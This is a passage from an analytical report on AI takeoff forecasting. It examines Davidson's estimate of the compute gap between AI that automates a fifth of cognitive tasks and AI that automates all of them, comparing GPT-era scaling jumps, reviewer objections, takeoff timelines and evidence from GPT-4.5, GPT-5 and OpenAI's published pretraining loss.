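The right-hand column is a forecast of how much effective compute developers will add by a certain date. It would be the same even if full automation needed 20 OOMs. Aschenbrenner bases his claim about what full automation needs on the comparison with schoolchildren, which leads him to expect that one more improvement the size of GPT-2 to GPT-4 might be enough. This report counts that improvement as two jumps.

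He counts "unhobbling" separately, meaning changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as tuning, tools and time to reason. GPT-4 could usefully think for a few hundred tokens, which he compared to a few minutes of human thought. Letting it think for millions of tokens, equivalent to several months of human thought, would take about 4 OOMs more compute per answer. Based on evidence from the board game Hex, he guessed that this might improve a model as much as 3 OOMs more training compute, or about the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If he is right, some of the remaining improvements may not need a larger training run, and counting them all as jumps in training compute would overstate the gap.

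His endpoint is AI that could fully do the job of an AI researcher or engineer. He expected that such systems could automate basically all jobs that people can do remotely, though he allowed that robotics might take longer. Davidson's endpoint is probably a little further away, because the cognitive tasks he counts include the thinking part of physical jobs.

Aschenbrenner's 5 OOMs matches the result of Davidson's two-jump calculation, but the two disagree widely on how far GPT-4 is from full automation. If GPT-4's algorithms were 15 times as efficient as those of 2020, its training run used about 3 × 10²⁶ effective FLOP. Davidson's central scenario puts the automation of 20 percent of tasks at 10³² and full automation at 10³⁶. Those points are about 5.5 and 9.5 OOMs beyond GPT-4, so his distance to full automation is nearly twice Aschenbrenner's.

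Davidson's estimate of the gap also depends on how much compute full automation needs. If it needed only 10³⁰ effective FLOP, his best guess for the gap would fall to 2 or 3 OOMs, and if it needed 10³⁸ or more, his guess would rise to 5 or 6. Aschenbrenner's distance of 5 OOMs beyond GPT-4 ends at about 3 × 10³¹. If that is where full automation lies, Davidson's rule would put the gap at about 3 OOMs, leaving 2 between GPT-4 and the 20 percent mark.

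### How many human standard deviations does an OOM buy?

In *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, estimated that each OOM of effective compute improves AI by about 1.2 standard deviations (SDs) of human ability within a profession, with "huge error bars". In his scenario, the same OOM would also let developers run 3 times as many copies at 1.25 times the speed.

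Part of his evidence is the exams that OpenAI gave to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Converting their percentiles into SDs, he found these gains:

| Exam | Gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| LSAT | 1.2 SDs |
| SAT reading and mathematics | 0.5 SDs |
| GRE quantitative | 1.0 SDs |
| GRE verbal | 1.4 SDs |
| AP Calculus | 1.9 SDs |

The average is 1.2 SDs, and Greenblatt estimated that 1 to 1.5 OOMs of effective compute separated the models, so the rate is around 1 SD per OOM. His list leaves out the GRE essay, on which the two models scored the same, and including it lowers the average to 1.0. His estimates from other evidence were higher, at 2 to 6 SDs per OOM from the relation between human brain size and IQ and 2 to 4 from AlphaGo Zero, a version of DeepMind's Go program that learned by playing itself.

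Greenblatt illustrates SDs with a profession of 2 million people, in which the median worker ranks 1 millionth. A worker one SD above the median ranks about 300,000th, and one three SDs above ranks about 2,700th. Five SDs above is slightly better than the best person in the field. At 1.2 SDs per OOM, going from the median to the top takes about 4.2 OOMs.

That covers a different stretch from Davidson's 4-OOM gap, though the two look similar. Davidson's gap ends at AI that can do the work as well as a human professional, and an AI that matched the median worker in every occupation would already be near that point. Most of the improvement from the median worker to the best would come after the gap. Greenblatt wanted the rate in order to estimate how far AI would surpass people in the year after it fully automates AI research.

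We can still apply his rate to the gap if we guess which part of the human range the gap corresponds to. In his own argument from brain size, Davidson guessed that going from an IQ of 45 to 155 would cross the gap, and he also considered a narrower range of 70 to 125. An SD is 15 IQ points, so these ranges are 7.3 and 3.7 SDs wide.

| IQ range | Davidson's rate, from brain size | Greenblatt's rate, mostly from AI models |
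|---|---|---|
| 45 to 155 | 2 OOMs | 6.1 OOMs |
| 70 to 125 | 1 OOM | 3.1 OOMs |

The conversion is rough, because IQ compares people with the whole population, while Greenblatt's rate applies within a profession. He acknowledged mixing the two kinds of SD in his estimate. Still, the gap in the table is about three times as wide when the rate of improvement is measured on AI models as when it is inferred from brains.

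### The general formula

With a count of jumps and a size for each, the calculation is one multiplication:

effective FLOP gap = number of jumps × OOMs per jump

| Jumps from 20 percent to all tasks | 2 OOMs each | 2.5 OOMs each | 3 OOMs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 7.5 | 9 |

The 2-OOM column matches Davidson's jump after correcting for GPT-3's undertraining. It also matches either jump measured in raw compute, but an answer based on raw compute isn't comparable with his gap. The 2.5-OOM column is his jump before the correction, and the 3-OOM column is roughly the increase in effective compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

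The number of jumps affects the estimate more than their size does. Two jumps take 4 to 6 OOMs, depending on the column. If the number could be anywhere from one to three, the range is 2 to 9 OOMs, which is as wide as Davidson's range of 1 to 8. Published work on compute and algorithms can narrow the choice of column, but nobody has comparable evidence for the number of jumps.

The number of jumps and the compute per jump also have to refer to the same jump. Davidson's "two" means two improvements as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 by more than that on most scales, so fewer jumps of the later kind should be needed. On METR's short tasks, the later improvement was 1.3 times as large in percentage points, so two of the earlier improvements equal about 1.5 of the later ones. At 3 OOMs each, the gap is 4.6 OOMs. On MMLU scores corrected for guessing, the later improvement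 was 2.3 times as large, and the gap is 2.6 OOMs. Multiplying Davidson's two by the 3 OOMs of the later jump gives 6, but this combines the size of the GPT-2 to GPT-3 improvement with the compute increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

### An illustration with task share on a curve

One way to count the jumps is to assign each model a task share, assume a shape for the curve that joins these shares, and extend it. The calculation below uses made-up task shares for illustration, so its results are not estimates of the gap.

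Suppose task share follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of effective compute. The log-odds of the task share then rises by a fixed amount with every OOM:

rise per OOM = (log-odds of GPT-4's share − log-odds of GPT-3's share) ÷ OOMs between them

effective FLOP gap = (log-odds of 99% − log-odds of 20%) ÷ rise per OOM

The curve never quite reaches 100 percent, so 99 percent stands for all tasks. The log-odds are −1.39 at 20 percent and 4.60 at 99 percent, a distance of 5.98.

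If GPT-3 could readily perform 0.1 percent of cognitive tasks and GPT-4 could perform 1 percent, with 3 OOMs between them, the log-odds rose from −6.91 to −4.60, or 0.77 per OOM. Going from 20 to 99 percent of tasks takes a rise of 5.98, so the gap would be about 7.8 OOMs.

If GPT-4 could instead perform 5 percent of tasks, its log-odds were −2.94 and log-odds rose by 1.32 per OOM, so the gap is about 4.5 OOMs. At 3 OOMs per jump, closing the gap takes 2.6 jumps in the first case and 1.5 in the second.

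A difference of 4 percentage points in what GPT-4 could do thus changes the gap by 3.3 OOMs, or a factor of about 2,000 in compute. The available evidence can't settle which figure is right, since the defensible range for GPT-4 runs from 2 to 15 percent. GPT-3's share matters just as much:

| GPT-3's task share | GPT-4's task share | Gap from 20% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 7.8 OOMs |
| 0.1% | 5% | 4.5 OOMs |
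| 0.1% | 15% | 3.5 OOMs |
| 0.5% | 5% | 7.6 OOMs |
| 0.5% | 15% | 5.0 OOMs |
| 1% | 5% | 10.9 OOMs |
| 2% | 8% | 12.4 OOMs |

The last row shows how tuning affects the comparison. A tuned GPT-3 might well have been able to do 2 percent of tasks, and using that figure makes the step to GPT-4 look smaller and the number of jumps remaining look larger. The ranges for a tuned GPT-3 and for GPT-4 overlap. If both models could do 3 percent of tasks, the curve would be flat and would never reach 20 percent.

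The definition of "all tasks" has a similar effect. If 95 percent counts as all, the first two gaps shrink from 7.8 and 4.5 OOMs to 5.6 and 3.3. If all means 99.9 percent, they grow to 10.8 and 6.3.

The choice of curve makes the largest difference. Each of the following passes exactly through the same two points:

| Shape of the curve | GPT-3 at 0.1%, GPT-4 at 1% | GPT-3 at 0.1%, GPT-4 at 5% |
|---|---|---|
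| Share multiplies by a fixed factor with each OOM | 2.1 OOMs | 1.2 OOMs |
| Logistic | 7.8 OOMs | 4.5 OOMs |
| S-curve based on the normal distribution | 12.4 OOMs | 6.6 OOMs |
| Share grows by a fixed number of points with each OOM | 263 OOMs | 48 OOMs |

In the top row, AI automates the last tasks as quickly as the first, and the bottom row is absurd. It is harder to choose between the middle two rows, which both use standard S-shaped curves for this kind of data. The curves are almost the same near 50 percent but flatten at different rates towards 0 and 100 percent, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 are both near 0.

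An S-curve of either kind is symmetrical, so fitting one to the bottom of the range also fixes the top. If the share of tasks rose slowly from 0.1 percent to 1 percent, the curve will rise just as slowly from 99 percent to 99.9 percent. But the easiest tasks for AI may vary in difficulty for reasons that don't apply to the hardest ones, such as which kinds of text were plentiful on the internet. Davidson's argument about piecemeal automation suggests a lopsided curve, which would stay low for a long time and then climb steeply once AI could do most of the parts of most jobs. In that case, fitting a symmetrical curve to two models near the bottom would overestimate the gap.

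## Deciding what the count bounds and how much weight it deserves

The two jumps, of about 2.5 OOMs of compute each, add up to 5 OOMs between AI that can do a fifth of language tasks and AI that can do all of them. The effective FLOP gap covers all cognitive tasks, not only language tasks, so the 5 OOMs could be an estimate of the gap, a minimum for it, or a measure of something else. From this kind of evidence, Davidson derived a soft minimum of 4 OOMs and a tentative best guess of 5. One of his reviewers doubted that most of this evidence belonged in the calculation.

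### One domain or many

*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, the unsigned review of Davidson's draft, describes the gap as the difference in training compute between the useful task that is easiest for AI and the one that is hardest. Measuring it requires comparing different tasks, because progress on one kind of task shows only how quickly AI improves at that kind. The reviewer pointed out that AI had already passed the whole human range in many domains while barely starting on others.

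The first quantity only weakly constrains the second, as a made-up economy shows. Suppose the economy has three equally valuable kinds of work, and in each, AI needs 2 OOMs to go from useless to expert, picking up tasks at a steady rate.

| When AI starts on each kind of work | OOMs within each kind | Gap from 20% to 100% of all work |
|---|---|---|
| All three at 10²⁸ FLOP | 2 | 1.6 OOMs |
| At 10²⁸, 10³¹ and 10³⁴ FLOP | 2 | 6.8 OOMs |

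Someone who studied any one kind of work would find 2 OOMs in both economies.

The reviewer thought that evidence from a single domain could make the gap look too large or too small. It can look too large because the human range includes people nobody would pay to do the task. Only the very best Go players earn a living from the game, and the difference between a beginner and a champion also reflects practice and motivation. Davidson partly allowed for this by also measuring Go from just below professional level, which halves the range. The gap can look too small because evidence from one domain leaves out how much harder some domains are for AI than others. The reviewer wanted Davidson to remove much of this evidence, put more weight on comparisons between domains, and explain how each remaining item bears on the gap.

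This objection applies less to the GPT count than to Go. "Language tasks" include customer emails, legal research and programming, so going from a fifth of them to all of them already covers a range of difficulty. In *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson agrees that crossing the human range is easier in one domain than in all of them, and says this applies especially to Go. He considers it only somewhat true of the GPT models, because the full space of cognitive tasks "isn't that much broader than language-based tasks".

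### A minimum that can give way

Davidson is right to call the minimum soft. Counting other kinds of work alongside language work can raise the compute needed for full automation, but it can also raise the compute needed for partial automation, in which case the gap may shrink.

Suppose language work earns half of all wages, and AI can do 20 percent of it at 10³¹ FLOP, 40 percent at 10³³ and all of it at 10³⁶. The gap between 20 and 100 percent of language work is then 5 OOMs. If every other task needs more than 10³³ FLOP, AI reaches 20 percent of the whole economy only when it can do 40 percent of language work, so the gap for the whole economy starts at 10³³ FLOP.

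| Compute for the hardest task outside language | Gap for the whole economy |
|---|---|
| 10³⁶ FLOP or less | 3 OOMs |
| 10³⁸ FLOP | 5 OOMs |
| 10⁴⁰ FLOP | 7 OOMs |

In this economy, 5 orders of magnitude is a minimum only if the hardest work outside language needs at least 100 times as much compute as the hardest language work.

The reviewer also objected to how Davidson seemed to combine his evidence. If one argument shows that the gap is at least 1 OOM and another shows that it is at least 4, then it is at least 4. Averaging them gives 2.5, which contradicts the second argument. The reviewer thought Davidson should roughly use the highest lower bound.

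This matters most for the evidence from brains. The reviewer imagined sorting tasks by how intelligent a person must be to do them and, separately, by how much harder they are for a machine than for a person. Comparing brains of different sizes bears only on the first. Automation involves both kinds of difficulty, so brain comparisons can give only a lower bound, possibly a very loose one.

Taking the largest minimum is correct if every minimum is certain, but Davidson's are guesses. Suppose five independent guesses at the same quantity are right on average, each with a standard deviation of 1 OOM. The largest of the five will be about 1.2 OOMs too high on average, because taking the largest tends to select a guess that errs upwards.

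The answer also depends on which arguments one accepts. Davidson's largest minimum is 5 OOMs, from an argument about long tasks that he has little confidence in. Without that argument, the largest is 4 OOMs, from Go and the GPT models, which is the evidence the reviewer wanted to discard. If both are excluded, the largest is 3 OOMs, from comparisons between benchmarks.

The reviewer's rule is still a useful check, since anyone who believes the minimum is 4 OOMs should have a best guess above 4. Davidson's overall best guess is 4 because he has some doubts about the minimum and some strong reasons to go lower.

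### Long projects, reliability and perception

Davidson's reply to the domain objection holds only if language work is a fair sample of cognitive work. The most likely exceptions are long projects, work that tolerates few mistakes, and work that requires seeing or hearing.

Training a model to do long projects may take a lot of compute. Davidson borrows the idea of horizon length from Ajeya Cotra, whose "biological anchors" report his framework extends. Horizon length is the amount of data a model must process, on average, before one can tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. If a second of work is enough for some tasks and full automation needs a year, testing each change takes about 30 million times as much data for full automation. For a model of the same size, that is a gap of 7.5 OOMs in compute. Davidson expects a smaller gap, such as 10 seconds against a month,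 or about 5 OOMs. He also calls the concept's usefulness debatable.

The GPT models give some reason to share that doubt. On METR's tests, the length of task a model could complete half the time rose from about 9 seconds for GPT-3 to about 5 minutes for GPT-4. OpenAI trained both mainly to predict the next word, so GPT-4 didn't need training on minutes-long tasks to complete them. If two more jumps each multiplied the length by the same factor of 34, it would reach about 95 hours, or more than two working weeks. That fits Davidson's two jumps fairly well. But the estimate covers only software tasks, assumes a 50% success rate, and attributes all the gains to compute, though some of them came from better algorithms and tuning.

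Reliability is a separate problem, and Davidson contrasts drafting an email with driving. A person can read an email before it goes out, so an AI that gets one in ten wrong may still save time, but an AI driver with a similar error rate would be useless. Long projects also need reliability, because errors accumulate. If an AI gets each step of a 100-step project right 99 percent of the time, it completes the whole project correctly only 37 percent of the time. To reach 90 percent, it would have to make about a tenth as many errors per step.

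This kind of difficulty arises in language work such as drafting contracts, so a count of "all language tasks" should include it. But people who tried GPT-2 and GPT-3 mostly saw short pieces of text, so they had little chance to learn how fast rare errors disappear. Some gains in reliability may take little compute. Instruction tuning, for example, used almost none and roughly halved how often GPT-3 made things up when answering from a supplied text.

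The reply applies least well to perception. Davidson's definition of cognitive work includes a plumber's inspection of a leak, but GPT-2 and GPT-3 worked only with text, so the difference between them is no evidence about such work. Davidson also lists transferring skills from a simulator to the real world as a possible source of extra difficulty.

One comparison suggests how much compute other kinds of training can take. AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game *StarCraft II*, had 139 million parameters and took about 2 × 10²³ FLOP to train. GPT-1, the predecessor to GPT-2, had 117 million parameters and took about 10¹⁹ FLOP. AlphaStar learned by reinforcement learning, meaning from the results of its own play, and needed about 4 OOMs more compute than a language model of similar size. Davidson thought this gap was typical but hadn't checked it against other systems, and he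 attributed part of it to longer horizons and noisier training data.

The reviewer noted that this compute requirement could add to the spread among language tasks. If that spread is 4 OOMs and some paid work needs AlphaStar-style training, the easiest and hardest tasks could be more than 8 OOMs apart. That matters only if such work is a real part of the economy and developers find no way to train for it with less compute.

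Davidson's reply therefore works for the range of subjects that office work covers, but less well for work that takes a long time, allows few mistakes or is physical. All three exceptions suggest that the GPT count is too low.

### Reasons the count could be too high

Davidson warns, however, that people may underrate differences between weak systems, which would make the estimate too high. Suppose observers perceived only two-thirds of GPT-3's true improvement on GPT-2 but correctly judged the distance from 20 percent of tasks to all of them. Two improvements of the size they perceived would then equal about 1.3 real ones, and the estimate would fall from 5 OOMs to 3.3, below the 4-OOM minimum.

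Benchmarks don't fix this, because GPT-2 scored so close to chance on tests such as MMLU that they barely measured its ability. The jump to GPT-4 is easier to judge, since GPT-4 scored within the human range on many exams. That is a reason to take seriously Scott Alexander's impression in *Davidson on takeoff speeds* that one such jump may not be enough to get from partial to full automation. He was less convinced by an estimate based on differences in human ability. If less intelligent people can do a fifth of jobs, brain sizes suggest a compute gap of under one order of magnitude, but he noted that AI could already write coherent, well-spelled essays that some of those people couldn't.

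The other reason for a lower count is that it is hard to automate only part of a job. Davidson illustrates how large this effect could be with a toy model in which firms can't automate any of a job until AI can do 80 of its 90 small tasks. If each job's tasks are drawn at random from the 100 in the economy, AI must learn about 88 of them before a fifth of all work can be automated, which leaves only about 12 to learn.

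Davidson's starting point is an AI that firms could put to work on a fifth of tasks within a year. In the toy model, such an AI already has most of the skills it needs, so counting jumps from an AI with a fifth of human language skills starts much too early. With more time, firms could reorganise their work around a partly capable AI, which would weaken the argument. Davidson didn't expect them to have many decades, because his framework suggested that AI would cross even a large gap in under 20 years.

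The reviewer accepted that awkward workflows shorten takeoff but doubted that a narrower gap is a good way to represent them. A delay between inventing a system and using it changes how takeoff unfolds as well as how long it lasts. For example, growth can't keep accelerating without limit if each advance takes at least a few months to come into use. The reviewer asked Davidson either to model the delays directly or to argue that they shrink towards zero as AI improves.

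### What the GPT evidence contributes to the total

Davidson rated each line of evidence from 1 to 5 by how much weight he gave it. He described all the entries as very tentative.

| Evidence | What it suggests about the gap | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for full automation | Sets an upper limit | 5 |
| What AI could do in 2022 | Tightens the upper limit | 3 |
| Horizon length | More than 5 OOMs | 2, or more if full automation needs a lot of compute |
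| Differences between domains | More than 3 OOMs, best guess 5, with 8 plausible | 4 |
| Progress within one domain, including GPT-2 to GPT-3 | More than 4 OOMs, best guess 5 | 3 |
| Animal brain sizes | Best guess 3 OOMs, with 1 plausible | 2 |
| Human brain size and IQ | Best guess 2 to 3 OOMs, with 0.5 plausible | 3 |
| Difficulty of partly automating jobs | Smaller | 4 |

Besides the GPT comparison, he drew on Go, language benchmarks, game-playing AI, brains, horizon length and the economics of partial automation.

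Davidson gives no formula for getting from these rows to his overall best guess of 4 OOMs. A weighted average of the five rows that contain best guesses or minimums is 4.2 OOMs, taking horizon length as 5 and human brains as 2.5. Leaving out the row on progress within one domain, which prompted the reviewer's strongest objection, lowers the average by only about 0.2 OOMs, to 4.0.

The number of jumps matters a little more. If that row assumed a single jump of 2.5 OOMs, the average would be 3.6, and with three jumps it would be 4.7. Relying on the GPT count alone would give a much wider range, from 2.5 to 7.5 OOMs.

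These averages understate the influence of the GPT models, which also affect other rows. Davidson's comparison between domains relies partly on projecting how larger versions of GPT-3 would do on benchmarks. His impressions of GPT-2 and GPT-3 also helped him judge that AI would need more than 10²⁷ effective FLOP to reach the 20 percent mark. A mistake about how much those models improved could therefore affect three rows, so the agreement between rows is weaker evidence than it looks.

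The first two rows matter most if full automation turns out to require little compute. If it requires 10³⁶ effective FLOP, Davidson's median, a starting point above 10²⁷ allows a gap of up to 9 OOMs. If it requires 10³⁰, the gap can be at most 3 OOMs, which is why his best guess falls to 2 or 3 OOMs if AI that can do everything is easy to train. At 10³⁸ or more, the upper limit hardly matters, horizon length and differences between domains matter more, and his best guess rises to 5 or 6 OOMs.

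The GPT count conflicts with the low estimate that full automation needs 10³⁰ effective FLOP. Going back two jumps, or 5 OOMs, puts the 20 percent mark at 10²⁵. GPT-4 probably used more than that, yet most evidence puts it below 20 percent of tasks. Either full automation needs more than 10³⁰, or the distance from 20 percent to full automation is less than two jumps. In his case for a slow takeoff, Davidson suggests drawing the first conclusion and using the width of the gap to set a minimum for the compute full automation needs. How far to raise the estimate depends on whether one trusts impressions of GPT models more than estimates based on brains, and neither is strong evidence.

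### From OOMs to years

Davidson's toy model converts the gap into time by considering only human investment. Effective compute in the largest training run grows at about 0.7 OOMs a year while developers can still devote a larger share of the world's AI chips to it, then slows to about 0.4. Growth averages roughly 0.5 OOMs a year over a 4-OOM gap, so takeoff lasts about eight years. A 2-OOM gap takes two or three years, less than half as long, because developers cross most of it during the fast period.

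His full model adds further limits on human investment, which lengthen takeoff from eight years to about 12. Including AI's contributions to research and economic output then shortens takeoff by a factor of about 2.5, to five years.

In Davidson's 10,000 simulations with randomly drawn inputs, the median gap was 3.3 OOMs, which shortened takeoff to about four years. Allowing for the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy shortened it to about three. *Monte Carlo analysis*, the results page on the model's website, gives a median takeoff of 2.9 years. A tenth of the simulations took less than 0.8 years and a tenth more than 12.5.

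| Method | Gap | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Toy model | 4 OOMs | 8 years |
| Toy model, narrower gap | 2 OOMs | 2 to 3 years |
| Full model, best-guess inputs | 4 OOMs | 5 years |
| Simulations, median | 3.3 OOMs | 3 years |

Both the size of the gap and the speed of crossing it are uncertain. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* use a median gap of about 3.5 OOMs and a speed of 1.3 OOMs a year, so crossing it takes about three years. Their fast case has a gap of 1 OOM and a speed of 2 OOMs a year, which takes six months. Their slow case has a gap of 8 OOMs and a speed of 0.5 OOMs a year, which takes 16 years.

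Later data support a higher speed. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, a revision of the model, replaces the original assumption that effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year with Epoch's estimate of about 12-fold. At that pace, crossing 4 OOMs takes about four years even if AI contributes nothing to research.

In the average of Davidson's rows, counting three GPT jumps instead of two adds about 0.5 OOMs to the gap. That is about one year at the toy model's average speed, or six months at the 12-fold pace. If the estimate relies on the GPT count alone, the extra jump adds 2.5 OOMs, which is about five years at the average speed or a little over two years at the 12-fold pace.

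### Why a narrower gap can delay full automation

A narrower gap makes takeoff shorter, but in Davidson's model it also makes full automation arrive later. He holds the compute needed for full automation fixed, so narrowing the gap means raising the compute needed for 20 percent automation. AI then takes longer to become useful, attract large investment and start speeding up research.

As a simplified example, suppose full automation takes 10 OOMs more compute than today's largest training run. People working alone add 0.5 OOMs a year, and after the 20 percent mark, AI's help multiplies that by 2.5, to 1.25 OOMs a year.

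| Gap | Years until 20% | Takeoff | Years until full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 OOMs | 12 | 3.2 | 15.2 |
| 2 OOMs | 16 | 1.6 | 17.6 |

The narrower gap shortens takeoff by 1.6 years and delays full automation by 2.4, or 1.5 years of delay for each year cut from takeoff. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson reports the same ratio from experimenting with the full model, where making takeoff two years shorter delays full automation by three. The exact match is partly luck, because in the full model AI's help builds up gradually instead of starting at 20 percent.

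The size of the delay also depends on when AI learns to do AI research, which the reviewer thinks could happen early or late. The work seems to require deep understanding and creativity, but much of it is coding, where computers can sometimes check answers automatically and generate unlimited training data. If AI can do this work long before it can do 20 percent of the economy's tasks, research speeds up before takeoff officially begins, and the position of the 20 percent mark matters less.

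Whether a narrower gap means earlier full automation depends on what one holds fixed. People who count jumps upwards from GPT-4 often have a view about when AI will reach 20 percent and use the count to work out how much further full automation is. If the 20 percent mark stays 6 OOMs away in the example above, a 2-OOM gap brings full automation in 13.6 years and a 4-OOM gap in 15.2.

Davidson fixed the upper end because he had a separate estimate for it, based mostly on brains. With that end fixed, he concluded that full automation is unlikely before 2060 only if it needs a great deal of compute and the gap is narrow. If the gap is wide, AI that can do part of the work would arrive early enough to help close the rest of it.

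## Checking the method against models after GPT-4

Counting jumps assumes that another hundredfold increase in compute would produce an improvement about as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a hundredfold increase would be about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. No finished training run of that size is publicly known, so the available tests rely on smaller increases in compute or less clean comparisons.

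The main obstacle was a shortage of chips. A 2025 Transformer article, *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, cites leaked data indicating that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. The newer H100 is about three times as good, so a run a hundred times larger would need about 800,000 of them for months. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch, estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips in total at the start of 2025, many of them in use serving users. He did not expect a pretraining run of even 10²⁷ FLOP before 2027.

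### GPT-4.5, a tenfold step

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, after two years in which all its new models were smaller than GPT-4. The blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, puts its pretraining compute at about ten times GPT-4's. OpenAI published no figure, but Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect describing the project as "aiming for another 10x jump". The run needed more chips than any single OpenAI cluster had, so the company spread it over several. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens, compared with $5 for GPT-4o, which also suggests a much larger model.

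GPT-4.5's tenfold increase in compute over GPT-4 is 1 order of magnitude (OOM). It came 23 months after GPT-4, and better algorithms at 1.7 to 3 times a year would add 0.4 to 0.9 OOMs over that period. The total of 1.4 to 1.9 effective OOMs is about 60 percent of the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so GPT-4.5 should have felt like a little over half that jump.

To many people it felt like much less. OpenAI's launch video showed GPT-4.5 making small gains over GPT-4o and doing worse than o3-mini, which cost a fiftieth as much. A month and a half later, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5. You told Transformer he believed OpenAI thought the model was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

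tmychow blames the comparison. By 2025 people had used GPT-4 Turbo, several versions of GPT-4o and the first reasoning models, and few still remembered the GPT-4 of March 2023. To separate the effect of pretraining, tmychow used eight text-only Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months of 2024. They range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and in so short a time Meta's methods can't have changed much, so most of the difference between them should come from compute. tmychow fitted a line relating their pretraining compute to their benchmark scores and extended it to GPT-4.5, which landed on the line or above it.

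That is the best evidence that pretraining kept improving models at the expected rate beyond GPT-4, but the test has weaknesses. A reader of the post pointed out that post-training had improved between generations, perhaps with the benchmarks in mind, and that outsiders have no access to the untuned models. The line also comes from another company's models.

### GPT-5, with less compute and better results

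GPT-5 followed in August 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), it was probably the first numbered GPT to use less training compute than the model before it, but it beat GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding and search. OpenAI had focused on post-training instead.

The new technique was reinforcement learning for reasoning. The model writes out a long chain of working before it answers, and developers reward the chains that reach a correct answer on problems a computer can check. Until about September 2024, most language models used roughly 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Epoch estimates that the reasoning techniques let a developer cut pretraining by about ten times and get the same performance:

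| | Pretraining | Post-training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older recipe | $200 million | $2 million | $202 million |
| With reasoning techniques | $20 million | $2 million | $22 million |

The dollar figures are illustrative, and Epoch warns that the tenfold saving is a rough estimate that varies by benchmark. Even so, the saving seriously undermines any measure based on training compute, because someone who compared these two models by compute alone would expect the second to be almost an OOM worse.

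Growth in post-training compute has a similar effect. Suppose a model uses 100 units of compute for pretraining and 1 for post-training. Epoch thinks tripling the post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling the pretraining compute. Tripling post-training raises the total from 101 units to 103, an increase of less than 0.01 OOMs, while tripling pretraining raises it to 301, an increase of almost half an OOM.

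Post-training can't keep improving models with so little added compute. Epoch cites an estimate that post-training compute can grow tenfold every four months. Starting at 1 percent of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining after eight months. Tripling it after that would double total training compute. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* makes the same argument about METR's results, where a one-time catch-up would move the long-run trend forward by less than a year. If that is right, the gains of 2024 and 2025 are weak evidence of how much the next order of magnitude of compute will improve models.

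Within reinforcement learning, though, the returns to compute look similar to those for earlier models. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research compared o1-preview, o1 and o3, three OpenAI reasoning models, on competitive programming and a school mathematics contest. Each did about one human standard deviation better than the last. OpenAI said o3 used ten times the compute of o1, and Greenblatt guessed that the step from o1-preview to o1 was similar. That is about one standard deviation per OOM, which is also roughly what he found between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. But the early OOMs of reinforcement learning took little additional compute, because developers started from so little.

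Reasoning models also use more compute when they answer, which doesn't count as training compute, so the same trained model can look weaker or stronger depending on how long its user lets it think. If most progress came from ever longer answers, the gains would stop when running the models became too expensive. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that this probably isn't the main source of recent progress. A simple check is whether the cost of running models on METR's tasks is doubling faster than their time horizons.

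Training compute is getting harder to define. A developer can use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and it isn't obvious whether to count the large model's compute in the small model's total. The usual figure also leaves out experiments, which used most of OpenAI's compute in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, while the final training run for its flagship model shrank.

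### OpenAI's record of pretraining alone

In November 2026, OpenAI released data that post-training can't distort. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published how well the company's base models predict text before anyone tunes them. The measure is log-perplexity, another name for the loss:

log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

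Lower is better. OpenAI measured 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a held-out sample of its own code. Converting the published figures back into probabilities makes them easier to read:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| MAI-2, a Microsoft model | 0.819 | 44% |
| Model behind OpenAI's first "groundbreaking" mathematics results | about 0.76 | 47% |

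Microsoft ran its model on OpenAI's test set with the same tokeniser, so its score can be compared with OpenAI's. Microsoft's model scored close to the base model for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's base models barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except for GPT-4.5, which scored about the same as GPT-5.5. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning.

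That goes slightly too far, because loss can stay flat while algorithms improve if a developer uses the improvements to save money. tmychow notes that leading models of mid-2024, such as GPT-4o, were 4 to 8 times smaller than GPT-4 and performed as well or better. OpenAI may have spent those years learning to reach GPT-4's loss with much less compute, which would be progress in effective compute even though the loss didn't improve.

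The loss then began to fall faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

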